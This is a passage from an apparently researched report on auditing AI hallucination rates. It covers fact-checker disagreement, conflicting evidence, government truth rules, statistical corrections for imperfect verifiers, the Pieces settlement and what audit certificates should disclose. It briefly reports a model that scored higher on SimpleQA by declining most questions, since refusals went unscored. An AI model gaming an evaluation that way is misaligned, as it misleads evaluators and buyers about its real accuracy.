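| A page is probably wrong | 5 | No, but a better source would |

By this count, better wording could settle about 60% of the conflicts. If the same were true of the 60 disputed claims in the opening example, 24 would remain, and the gap between the strictest and most lenient rules would shrink from 6 points to 2.4. This estimate is rough, because Cattan and colleagues deliberately chose questions likely to produce conflicts, and some were matters of opinion, such as whether humans are fundamentally good or evil.

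A verifier that reads only search snippets would report more disagreement than there is. Google's snippets for a question about when Toyota "first came" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but in the full articles these dates referred to different events in the company's history. Cattan and colleagues therefore gave their annotators longer passages from the pages.

The auditor also has to judge the claim the model made, which may be vague. Evans and colleagues discuss the claim that Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world, which is true by height but not by volume. They suggest scoring each interpretation and weighting it by how likely a listener is to understand the claim that way. If nine in ten listeners would think of height, the claim would score 0.9. This is fairer than choosing one meaning, but someone has to estimate the weights, and an auditor who needs a yes-or-no verdict still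 has to set a cut-off.

### How often fact-checkers agree

Professional fact-checkers follow published standards and often check the same politicians, so their verdicts can be compared to test how far careful people agree. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact with Snopes, a website that investigates rumours. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) summarises Lim's result and a similar study of five Brazilian organisations. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers campaign advertisements that at least two of three American organisations had checked.

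| Comparison | Shared claims | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lim: PolitiFact and the Washington Post, 2013–2016 | 77 | 64% |
| Five Brazilian organisations, 2022 election | 142 | 68% |
| Lee and colleagues: Snopes and PolitiFact, 2016–2022 | 749 | 70% |
| American Press Institute: campaign advertisements, 2008 and 2012 | 150 | 95–100% |

Much of the difference between these figures comes from how each study defined agreement. PolitiFact has six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", and the Washington Post gives up to four Pinocchios. According to Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, the communication scholar Michelle Amazeen treated all degrees of inaccuracy as equal and so found high agreement on advertisements in the same two campaigns. Lim compared the degrees and found that the organisations agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements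 in the "half true" to "mostly false" range.

An early version of Lim's study divided each rating scale into a true half and a false half, so neighbouring ratings near the middle became opposites. It reported that 14 of 70 statements had received completely opposite ratings, and some news outlets ran headlines saying that fact-checkers couldn't agree on the truth. Poynter pointed out that no statement had a fully true rating from one organisation and a fully false rating from the other. An auditor who converts graded ratings into "supported" and "refuted" will create disagreements in the same way.

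Lee and colleagues examined the 228 cases where Snopes and PolitiFact gave different ratings. They attributed 98 to differences in the rating scales, since Snopes also uses labels such as "scam" and "satire". In 57 cases, the claims differed in an important detail. In another 59, the organisations emphasised different things. For example, both found that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise, but Snopes rated the claim false and PolitiFact rated it mostly false because office budgets had gone up. Timing explained 13 cases, in which Snopes had called a claim unproven and PolitiFact had found it false.

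The one remaining contradiction was over what the politician Ben Carson meant when he wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and PolitiFact took it to include any American, so they disagreed on whether Carson had said that illegal immigrants who vote should be stripped of citizenship.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the two organisations agree almost completely. That is a reasonable defence of the organisations' honesty and competence, but an auditor needs a verdict on each claim, and differences in emphasis or timing can change that verdict. Excluding the 57 pairs that were about different claims, the organisations differed for such reasons on 73 of the remaining 692 pairs, or about a tenth. Some of those differences were only of degree, so a simple true-or-false verdict would remove them.

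The agreement figures may also be too high. A program matched the claims by their wording, and in the appendix on matching claims, Lee and colleagues report that a quarter of its matches were wrong when they tested it on Lim's data. They inspected only the pairs with different ratings, so the pairs with the same rating may include unrelated claims that both happened to be false. This is quite likely because fact-checkers mostly investigate suspicious claims. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports that of 214,646 claims in *ClaimReview*, a shared database of fact-checks, 76.3% were rated false, 19.4% unclear or mixed, and 4.3% true. Two organisations that assigned these three ratings at random, in those proportions, would agree 62% of the time.

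*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine et al., 2023) compared the Washington Post and PolitiFact on statements that Donald Trump made as president. The two outlets' grades had a correlation of 0.45 across 109 statements that both had checked. The Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection, but PolitiFact called it half true because he had once received an award for donating land.

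Markowitz and colleagues report near-complete agreement on whether statements were true or false at all. Their main comparison could hardly have shown anything else, because the Post's database contained only false and misleading statements. In a better test, they looked up 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, and only one appeared in the Post's database. But they searched for the same wording, so they could have missed others.

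These studies don't measure how often fact-checkers would disagree about ordinary chatbot claims, which are mostly true and rarely political. They do show that an auditor can seldom get a second opinion from published fact-checks. Lim found that only one statement in ten had been checked by both organisations, and just 6.4% of the claims Snopes checked had a match at PolitiFact.

### Conflicting evidence on the web

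Web evidence is easier to find than a second fact-check, but it can support both sides of a question. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) introduces ConflictingQA, a set of contentious yes-or-no questions written by GPT-4, such as whether longer website content ranks better on Google. For each question, a program searched the web for a statement of the "yes" answer and one of the "no" answer. The final set contains questions for which it found evidence on both sides.

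VeriScore searches only for the claim itself, which favours pages that agree with it. Searching for the opposite of each claim as well would reveal where references disagree.

*AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of 4,568 real claims for testing automated fact-checking, labels each claim as supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The fourth label separates claims with strong evidence on both sides from claims with no evidence, which a three-verdict scheme would group together as insufficient. The dataset also records each claim's date and location, which helps resolve conflicts caused by imprecise wording, and includes a written explanation of each verdict.

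But the fourth label combines cherry-picked claims with claims that have conflicting evidence. A cherry-picked claim can be literally true but mislead by leaving something out, while a claim with conflicting evidence may be false. An auditor measuring falsehoods would want to count the two separately.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model's claims face conflicting evidence. The method splits an answer into claims and compares each one with every document separately. A claim counts as conflicting if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. On 2,293 test examples, the method correctly identified whether there was a conflict 93% of the time. The researchers examined 50 of its errors and found that the answer key was wrong in 28.

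They then gave models conflicting web pages for 100 ConflictingQA questions and asked for a three-paragraph report on the subject of each. About half of the claims in the reports had evidence on both sides (51% for GPT-5.4-Mini). On material like this, the rule for handling conflicting evidence can decide the verdict on about half of the claims.

However, the published averages imply that when GPT-5.4-Mini's claims had evidence on both sides, at most about 28% of the relevant documents contradicted the claim. A majority rule would therefore accept most of these claims. The share is low partly because a document counts as supporting a claim if it backs any part of it.

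Instructions to acknowledge disagreement and attribute information made little difference. GPT-5.4-Mini's share fell by one point, and Qwen3-32B's rose by two. Liu and colleagues suspect that the scoring method is part of the reason. It may split a balanced sentence such as "A reports a benefit, but B reports none" into two claims, that there is a benefit and that there is none, each of which conflicts with some of the documents. An auditor has to keep "A reports" in the claim, or models that describe a dispute fairly will score no better than models that take sides.

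Telling a model that evidence conflicts with its claims doesn't always improve its answers. In another experiment, models answered TruthfulQA questions using ten web pages, then reconsidered their answers after being told which of their claims faced conflicting evidence. On the questions with conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers but changed 5 of its 171 correct answers to wrong ones.

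In one example, a model changed a correct answer to a wrong one when asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. According to the answer key, only importing and selling it is illegal, but several seemingly authoritative pages stated that chewing it is too. A majority rule would have given the same wrong answer. Liu and colleagues treat all sources equally and acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a dispute between experts from one between an expert and a conspiracy website.

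### Who should judge disputed claims

Evans and colleagues propose that institutions judge what AI systems say. Certification bodies would test systems before release, and adjudication bodies would rule on individual statements that someone had challenged. They recommend that the judges have ample resources, hear evidence from the developer, and publish detailed reasons in at least some cases. Evans and colleagues leave the exact structure open and look to courts, Wikipedia and prediction markets for ideas.

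One proposal is to penalise overconfidence on questions that the judges can't settle. A model would lose points for stating flatly that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but not for saying that minimum wages don't seem to reduce employment much in most places and that many people read the evidence differently.

In the opening example, if the model stated all 60 disputed claims with confidence, they would all count as failures and the failure rate would be 7.9%. If it hedged 40 of them appropriately, the rate would be 3.9%. The developer can therefore improve the score without guessing which reference the auditor prefers.

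The risk is that models will hedge everything. Evans and colleagues expect users to reject systems that add too many caveats, but a developer who needs a certificate may care more about satisfying the auditor than about annoying users. Cattan and colleagues offer a counterpart to the overconfidence rule, which is that a good answer is direct and does not introduce doubt when sources agree. An auditor could apply both standards and count needless hedging separately from false claims.

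Evans and colleagues worry most that a political or commercial interest will capture the judges. A government might appoint sympathetic people, whose verdicts would become precedents. If the institution also trained AI judges on those verdicts, the appointees' bias could last long after they left. Evans and colleagues therefore want judgments to rest on evidence rather than precedent, and consider it a warning sign if a standard forbids an opinion regardless of caveats.

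They also separate disputes where the evidence is unclear from those where powerful groups dislike the answer. Minimum wages are disputed for both reasons, while evolution is contested politically but not scientifically. If organised opposition were enough to make a claim "contested", a model would have to hedge on evolution. Calling a claim contested only when authoritative sources disagree avoids this, but someone still has to decide which sources are authoritative.

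### Governments as the authority

In territorial disputes, the rival authorities are governments, and a model's answer can depend on the language of the question. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduces BorderLines, a set of 726 questions in 49 languages about 251 disputed territories. In one example, a model assigned a territory to Spain when asked in Spanish or English and to Morocco when asked in Arabic. The paper attributes such differences to training data that presents different versions of the facts in different languages.

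If a model gives contradictory answers in Spanish and Arabic about who owns a territory, an auditor who used one reference for every language would mark one of the answers wrong. An auditor who checked the Spanish answer against Spanish sources and the Arabic answer against Moroccan ones might mark both correct. Comparing answers to the same question across languages would reveal the contradiction without requiring the auditor to decide who owns the territory.

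Governments have also begun to write standards of truth into AI rules. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The first requires models to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Developers can still sell other models to the public.

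In December 2025, the White House budget office issued instructions for carrying out the order. Agencies had to write the two principles into contracts for language models and had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The instructions rely largely on developer documents and a way for users to report bad answers, and they set no maximum falsehood rate.

The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty resembles the proposal by Evans and colleagues. But the order does not specify which sources to use to judge accuracy, so each agency must choose its own reference standard or leave it vague. The two principles may also conflict. The order lists "unconscious bias" among the concepts it associates with ideological distortion, but psychologists study unconscious bias and disagree about how much it affects behaviour. An accurate summary of this research might satisfy the first principle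 and still draw a complaint under the second.

China's rules on generative AI services for the public, in force since August 2023, require providers to take effective measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft required the content to be true and accurate, which no provider could have guaranteed. A 2024 technical document for providers comes closer to naming a reference. For sensitive uses such as medical information, it describes inaccurate content as content that seriously conflicts with common scientific knowledge or mainstream understanding.

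The same Chinese rules require content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that undermines national unity. These requirements don't affect the verdict on most scientific questions. But a provider could hardly cite foreign sources to defend an answer about Taiwan's status that contradicted the government. The rate on such questions would measure agreement with the state, as it would in an audit based on Ruwiki.

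### One authority, several, or none

The case for a single authority is mainly practical. Developers know in advance what standard they have to meet, every model faces the same test, and the regulator gets one number to compare with the limit. If the authority is an expert panel, it will also usually be right more often than an auditor who overrules it. The main objection is that its mistakes affect every model at once. Models that repeated an error would look more accurate than those that didn't, so developers would have a reason to train their models to agree with the authority. An error or a political appointment could then change what millions of people read.

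Using several authorities and publishing their disagreements makes this harder. In the opening example, the auditor would report 3.1% under A and 6.7% under B, and list the 60 disputed claims so readers could judge them. Evans and colleagues think that multiple judging bodies might be more robust while the institutions are new, because no single group could control them all, but that more bodies also give someone more chances to capture one. They suggest decentralised institutions as an alternative, since many dispersed participants may be harder to control.

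The main objection to using several authorities is that someone has to choose them, and a bad choice can make settled facts look disputed. Suppose the auditor adds a reference C, which rejects 30 of the claims that A and B both support. If rejection by any one reference is enough, the measured rate rises from 7.9% to 10.9%, even if C is a propaganda outlet. The auditor could admit only references that publish their methods and corrections and do well on claims with known answers. That would exclude the worst sources, but a reference that is reliable on settled facts can still be biased on contested ones.

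Combining the verdicts by majority vote would produce a single number again. Altuncu and colleagues object that a simple vote treats all fact-checkers as equally credible, thorough and free of political bias. Weighting the votes would address this, but the auditor would then have to defend the weights.

A politically balanced panel of ordinary people could also serve as the reference, and might win over those who distrust professional fact-checkers. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, asked 1,128 Americans to rate the accuracy of 207 news articles from their headlines and opening sentences. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same articles. The average ratings of small, balanced groups matched the professionals' average about as well as the professionals matched one another. This result is encouraging for news stories,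 but the study measured agreement rather than accuracy, and a balanced panel may do less well on technical subjects such as drug trials.

The third option is to leave out contested claims. The auditor then doesn't have to take sides, and the 2.0% rate in the opening example covers only claims on which A and B agree. This works well when few claims are in dispute. But in reports like those Liu and colleagues studied, it could remove about half the claims, including many that readers most wanted checked. The model's output on the excluded topics would also have no effect on its score.

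Excluding contested claims from scoring also gives interested parties a reason to create controversy. In the 1950s, tobacco companies paid for research and advertising that questioned the link between smoking and cancer. With that exclusion in place, a model could have denied the link without penalty for as long as the companies kept the dispute going.

Evans and colleagues suggest in a footnote that standards of different strictness could coexist. A system that largely avoids controversial statements could meet an "impartial" standard, which people on all sides might trust. A system that comments on disputed questions could meet a somewhat weaker standard by avoiding obvious falsehoods and adding suitable caveats. A school might choose the first kind of system for its pupils, while a policy analyst who needs help weighing the evidence on minimum wages would probably want the second.

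## Errors in the reference and what a certificate must state

Even when everyone accepts the same authority, a verifier that relies on it will reject some true claims and accept some false ones. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they use a cheap, imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Auditors can use the same methods, but they work worst when the rate to be certified is very low.

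### How medicine corrects for an imperfect test

Doctors describe a test by its sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. Researchers measure both by comparing the test with a better one, such as a biopsy. Any mistakes in the better test distort the comparison. For example, when a new scan finds a tumour that the biopsy missed, researchers count the scan's correct result as a false alarm. To reduce such errors, they may combine several tests, ask a panel of doctors to decide, or follow patients until the disease becomes obvious.

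In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In an audit, let *p* be the share of claims that the verifier flags as false, *Se* the share of false claims it flags, and *Sp* the share of true claims it leaves unflagged. If *F* is the true falsehood rate, the Rogan-Gladen correction is

F = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

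This is the same correction as θ = (q − α)/(s − α) in the opening section, rewritten for false claims instead of correct ones. Suppose the verifier flags 8% of a model's claims and catches 98% of the false ones. The corrected rate then depends on its specificity:

| Specificity | True claims wrongly flagged | Corrected falsehood rate |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 5% | 3.2% |
| 93% | 7% | 1.1% |
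| 92% | 8% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | −2.3% |

If specificity is 93% rather than 95%, the corrected rate falls by two thirds. Sensitivity matters much less, because there are few false claims to miss. If the verifier caught only 88% of false claims, the corrected rate at 95% specificity would rise from 3.2% to 3.6%.

An auditor who certifies a very low rate therefore has to know the verifier's false-alarm rate precisely. Suppose people check 200 true claims and find that the verifier wrongly flagged 10. Its specificity is probably about 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 97%, so the corrected rate could be from zero to about 5.5%. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point would take about 7,300 true claims. At the 25 minutes per claim that experts spent in the DeepFact study, checking them would take about 3,000 hours.

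The formula gives a negative rate whenever the verifier flags fewer claims than its false alarms alone should produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a model that decides whether two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. The model had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%) in a hand-labelled set, so the paper sets the corrected share to zero whenever the model matched a smaller percentage of pairs than that. An auditor who does the same should not present the zero as proof that the audited model makes no errors, because it means only that false alarms could account for all the flags.

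### Checking a random subsample

To estimate a verifier's sensitivity and specificity, an auditor takes a random sample of the claims and has people check them against a stronger, more expensive standard. The checkers could be specialists with access to archives and paywalled journals. The sample has to include claims the verifier did not flag, or the auditor will find false alarms but no missed errors.

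Lee, Zeng and colleagues explain how to correct for errors made by language models that grade other models' answers in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They simulated a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. Confidence intervals based on its raw scores hardly ever contained the true accuracy. When they applied the Rogan-Gladen correction, using 200 hand-labelled answers, and allowed for uncertainty in both of the grader's error rates, the intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

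They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the correction reduced the average error in the estimated win rates of all six models. The intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide. Intervals that wide may be enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but an auditor could not use them to certify that fewer than 5% of claims are false.

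*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two samples differently. It starts from the falsehood rate in the hand-checked sample, then uses the verifier to adjust for how typical that sample was. If *y* is the share of hand-checked claims that people found false, *p*₁ the share of those same claims that the verifier flagged, and *p* the share it flagged in the full audit, the estimate is

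F = y + λ(p − p₁).

The weight λ sets how much the verifier's results affect the estimate. The original method uses λ = 1, and a later version, PPI++, uses the value that makes the estimate most precise. Suppose the verifier flags 8% of 10,000 claims. Specialists check a random 1,000 of them and find 3.6% false, but the verifier had flagged 9% of that sample, so the sample probably contained a higher share of false claims than the full set. With λ = 0.4, the estimate falls to 3.2%.

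The choice of method greatly affects precision. The next table applies the standard variance formulas to the verifier above (98% sensitivity, 95% specificity) when 3.2% of claims are false. It assumes that people check 1,000 random claims and the verifier checks an unlimited number.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±1.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±1.3 points |
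| Human verdicts alone | ±1.1 points |
| PPI++, λ ≈ 0.4 | ±0.9 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the verifier and using human checks alone. Under the condition that Lee and colleagues derive, a verifier that is equally accurate on true and false claims must be right more than 97% of the time for the correction to beat human checking alone when 3% of claims are false. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to do better there, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

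An auditor can improve on all four methods by checking more of the flagged claims, where most of the false ones are, and then weighting the results. If people check 400 flagged and 600 unflagged claims, the flagged claims would contribute a margin of error of only about ±0.4 points. But even if people found no false claims among the 600, up to about 0.5% of all unflagged claims could still be false.

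These margins also assume that claims are independent, but a model that misidentifies a person may get ten claims wrong in one answer. The study of AI reviewers accounted for similar clustering by resampling whole papers to calculate its intervals, and an auditor can resample whole answers in the same way.

The Rogan-Gladen correction's one remaining advantage is that an auditor can reuse it. Prediction-powered inference needs a hand-checked sample that represents the claims under audit, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction needs only the verifier's two error rates. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, it stayed accurate when the share of correct answers differed between the hand-checked sample and the test set. But it assumes that the verifier's error rates are the same in both.

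### Where the correction fails

Error rates often differ by topic. Suppose a verifier has a specificity of 97% on familiar topics but only 77% on obscure ones, where coverage is thin. If a tenth of the hand-checked claims concern obscure topics, its overall specificity on them will be 95%. If the audited model's users ask about obscure topics twice as often, its specificity on the model's claims will be 93%. An auditor who relies on the 95% figure will report that 3.2% of claims are false when the true rate is 1.1%. Estimating the error rates separately for each kind of topic avoids this, but each estimate needs its own hand-checked claims.

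Some published corrections use too few labelled examples. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often models recommended items that were not in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the grader's specificity was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The grader also made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other. These partly cancelled, so the overall rate moved by only 4 points even though 24 individual verdicts were wrong.

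A correction also can't recover errors that the verifier never flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model that monitored AI agents carrying out transactions. In one batch, the model flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When *p* is zero, the corrected rate is zero or less, whatever the sensitivity. In other batches, the researchers estimated that there were three to six times as many defects as the model had flagged, but they treat this as only an order-of-magnitude estimate because they had not measured the model's specificity.

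Differences in the reference's error rate between models are more dangerous, because they can reverse a comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, James Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The grader, Mistral Large, was much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's, on which it did little better than guessing.

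| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With shared error rates, the correction made the result worse and produced an interval that clearly favoured the wrong model. PPI++ picked the right model but overstated its lead. A careful auditor would reject a grader this poor, but the correction with shared error rates also misled on mathematics questions, where the grader did considerably better. The models were almost level there, yet the correction gave Qwen a clear lead of 8.9 points. Fiedler recommends measuring the grader separately on each model, and making a weaker claim when the grader is poor or its accuracy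 differs between models.

When the auditor knows only the limits of the verifier's error rates, the corrected figure should be a range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such limits into its estimates. For example, if a verifier with sensitivity of at least 95% and specificity between 94% and 96% flags 8% of claims, the true rate is between about 2.1% and 4.4%, before accounting for sampling error.

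Mistakes are harder to correct for when the model shares them with the verifier and the human checkers, for example because they all relied on the same web page. Suppose 3% of a model's claims are false, and a third of those repeat mistakes that the verifier and the checkers also make. Even with a perfect correction for everything else, the audit will report that 2% are false. Checkers also become less independent if they know the verifier's verdict. In the study of recommenders, the labelling form displayed the verdict, and the grader came from the same company as one of the four models under test.

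Some claims have no stronger standard to check against. Hui and Walter published a partial solution for medical tests in 1980. By applying two imperfect tests to two populations with different rates of disease, statisticians can estimate the error rates of both tests without a perfect one. But the method assumes that the tests make mistakes independently and are equally accurate in both populations. Two language models trained on much the same web pages probably don't make mistakes independently, and their accuracy would probably differ between familiar and obscure topics.

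### Errors in the answers used to test verifiers

A correction can only be as accurate as the people who supply the labels. Even the DeepFact specialists, working alone, judged 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly.

In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), Seo, Han and colleagues examined how such mistakes affect comparisons between verifiers. They collected 1,749 examples from 14 datasets. Each example has a document, a statement and a label for whether the document supports the statement. Four language models checked every example. Where a model disagreed with the label, three more model judges assessed its reasoning. If all three approved the reasoning, the example went to human reviewers, who examined 344 in total.

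They found that 117 labels (6.7% of the collection) were wrong and another 159 examples (9.1%) were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, a reader had to know that "Red Devils" and "United" both refer to Manchester United. In others, the verdict depended on whether rounding was acceptable, as when the document gives 1000.3 and the statement gives 1000.

The researchers corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples, and retested several verifiers. Each score below is the average of a verifier's performance on supported statements and its performance on unsupported ones, out of 100.

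| Verifier | Original labels | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| R1-distilled Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| R1-distilled Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second place to fifth. An auditor who relied on the original labels would have chosen it over o1, which did better on the cleaned set.

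The new ranking may not be entirely fair to MiniCheck. Seo and colleagues left the four screening models out of the ranking, but people reviewed only examples where at least one of those models disagreed with the label, so the cleaning may still have favoured models that reason like them. The reviewers also couldn't find mistakes that all four models shared with the label, so the error rate found in the original labels is a minimum. Even at that rate, a perfect verifier tested against the original labels would appear to be wrong about 7% of the time. An auditor who measured a specificity of 93% might be seeing only errors in the labels.

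### The Pieces settlement

Regulators have already challenged a company over an advertised hallucination rate. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas firm, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company had recently announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than 1 in 100,000.

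The Texas Attorney General's Office alleged that these claims were false or misleading and had led four major hospitals to supply patient data. On 18 September 2024 it announced a settlement, which it called the first of its kind. The company told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately.

WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes the settlement's terms. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a measurement of its AI's output, it must disclose what the measurement means and how the company calculated it. Pieces must also tell customers about its products' known limitations, including risks to patients, and about the type of data and models used to train the products.

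The settlement did not establish the real error rate, and a rate as low as the advertised one would be very hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe error, an auditor would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none with a severe error. If the checker wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 sound summaries, false alarms alone would produce a measured error rate ten times the advertised one. The result would also depend on what counts as "severe" and on whether the rate is per summary or per claim.

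According to WilmerHale, however, the agreement lets Pieces avoid the disclosure if an independent auditor's findings support its advertising. That protects customers against an invented number, but they might still not learn which standard the auditor used.

### Missing details in OpenAI's system card

Two years later, similar questions arose about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose published hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% and back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation" behind that figure and omitted even the number of test items. The published card's table of contents lists the section on hallucinations as starting on page 19 and the next section on page 20. The only subsection listed under hallucinations covers the separate test on conversations that users had flagged.

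Without the number of items, nobody outside the company can calculate the sampling error. With 500 items, a rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of roughly two points, so a drop to 2% could be partly due to chance. With 10,000 items, the margin would be about 0.4 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain the drop.

Readers also need the definition to compare the figure with others. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on a knowledge benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's 4.2% probably concerns the model's claims about its own abilities, so the two figures don't contradict each other. But a buyer who saw both called "hallucination rate" could easily think one was wrong.

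Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that works on evaluation, told Forlini that scores often shift in the final hours before a launch because the model and test settings are still changing. He suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a result. OpenAI keeps a change log for the system card, and in one entry it says it corrected health scores after finding a misconfigured test. The log doesn't cover the launch announcement, where the hallucination figure had changed.

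### What a certificate must name

A certificate should give enough detail for another auditor to repeat the check and for a reader to recalculate the rate under different rules. It must name:

- **Sources and date:** which texts or people had authority, and which version of them the auditor used.
- **Search method:** who or what wrote the queries, the search provider, the number of results, how much of each page the verifier read, and whether the auditor saved the evidence.
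- **Conflict rule and missing-evidence rule:** both in the exact wording that the auditor applied.
- **Share of insufficient claims:** reported separately from the refuted share.
- **The verifier's measured errors:** how many true and false claims it misjudged, out of how many, who checked them, and whether they came from the model under audit.

The certificate also has to identify the model version and settings, explain how the auditor chose the questions, and report how many the model declined. Amatya and colleagues found that one model trained to be more factual scored higher on SimpleQA than its original version, but it declined most of the questions, and the scoring excluded refusals. They also found that changing the grader or the evidence source affected the results more than any of the training methods did.

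Developers might use this information to train for the test. An auditor can reduce that risk by publishing the rules but keeping the questions secret until the next audit. A long technical report is also no use to most buyers, so the essentials need to fit into a statement that can appear next to the number. For a hypothetical model, it might read:

> *A claim picked at random from one of Model X's answers has an estimated 3.2% chance of being false (95% interval: 2.3% to 4.1%). In October 2026 we put 10,400 randomly chosen user questions to version 3.1 at its default settings. It declined 400. For each other answer, a verifier checked one random claim against English Wikipedia as of 1 October, then against the text of the top ten Google results for a neutral query, which we saved. If sources conflicted, the claim counted as insufficient, and insufficient claims counted as false. The verifier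 found 1.5% of claims refuted and 6.5% insufficient. Specialists with access to archives rechecked a random 1,000 claims without seeing its verdicts. They counted 32 as false, including 9 they could not settle. The verifier had flagged 31 of those 32 and 48 of the other 968. We combined both sets of verdicts using PPI++.*

A reader who thinks unsettled claims should not count as false can remove the nine from the specialists' total, which lowers the estimate to about 2.3%. Someone who distrusts the specialists can use the verifier's own results, which give 8% or 1.5% depending on how the reader treats missing evidence.
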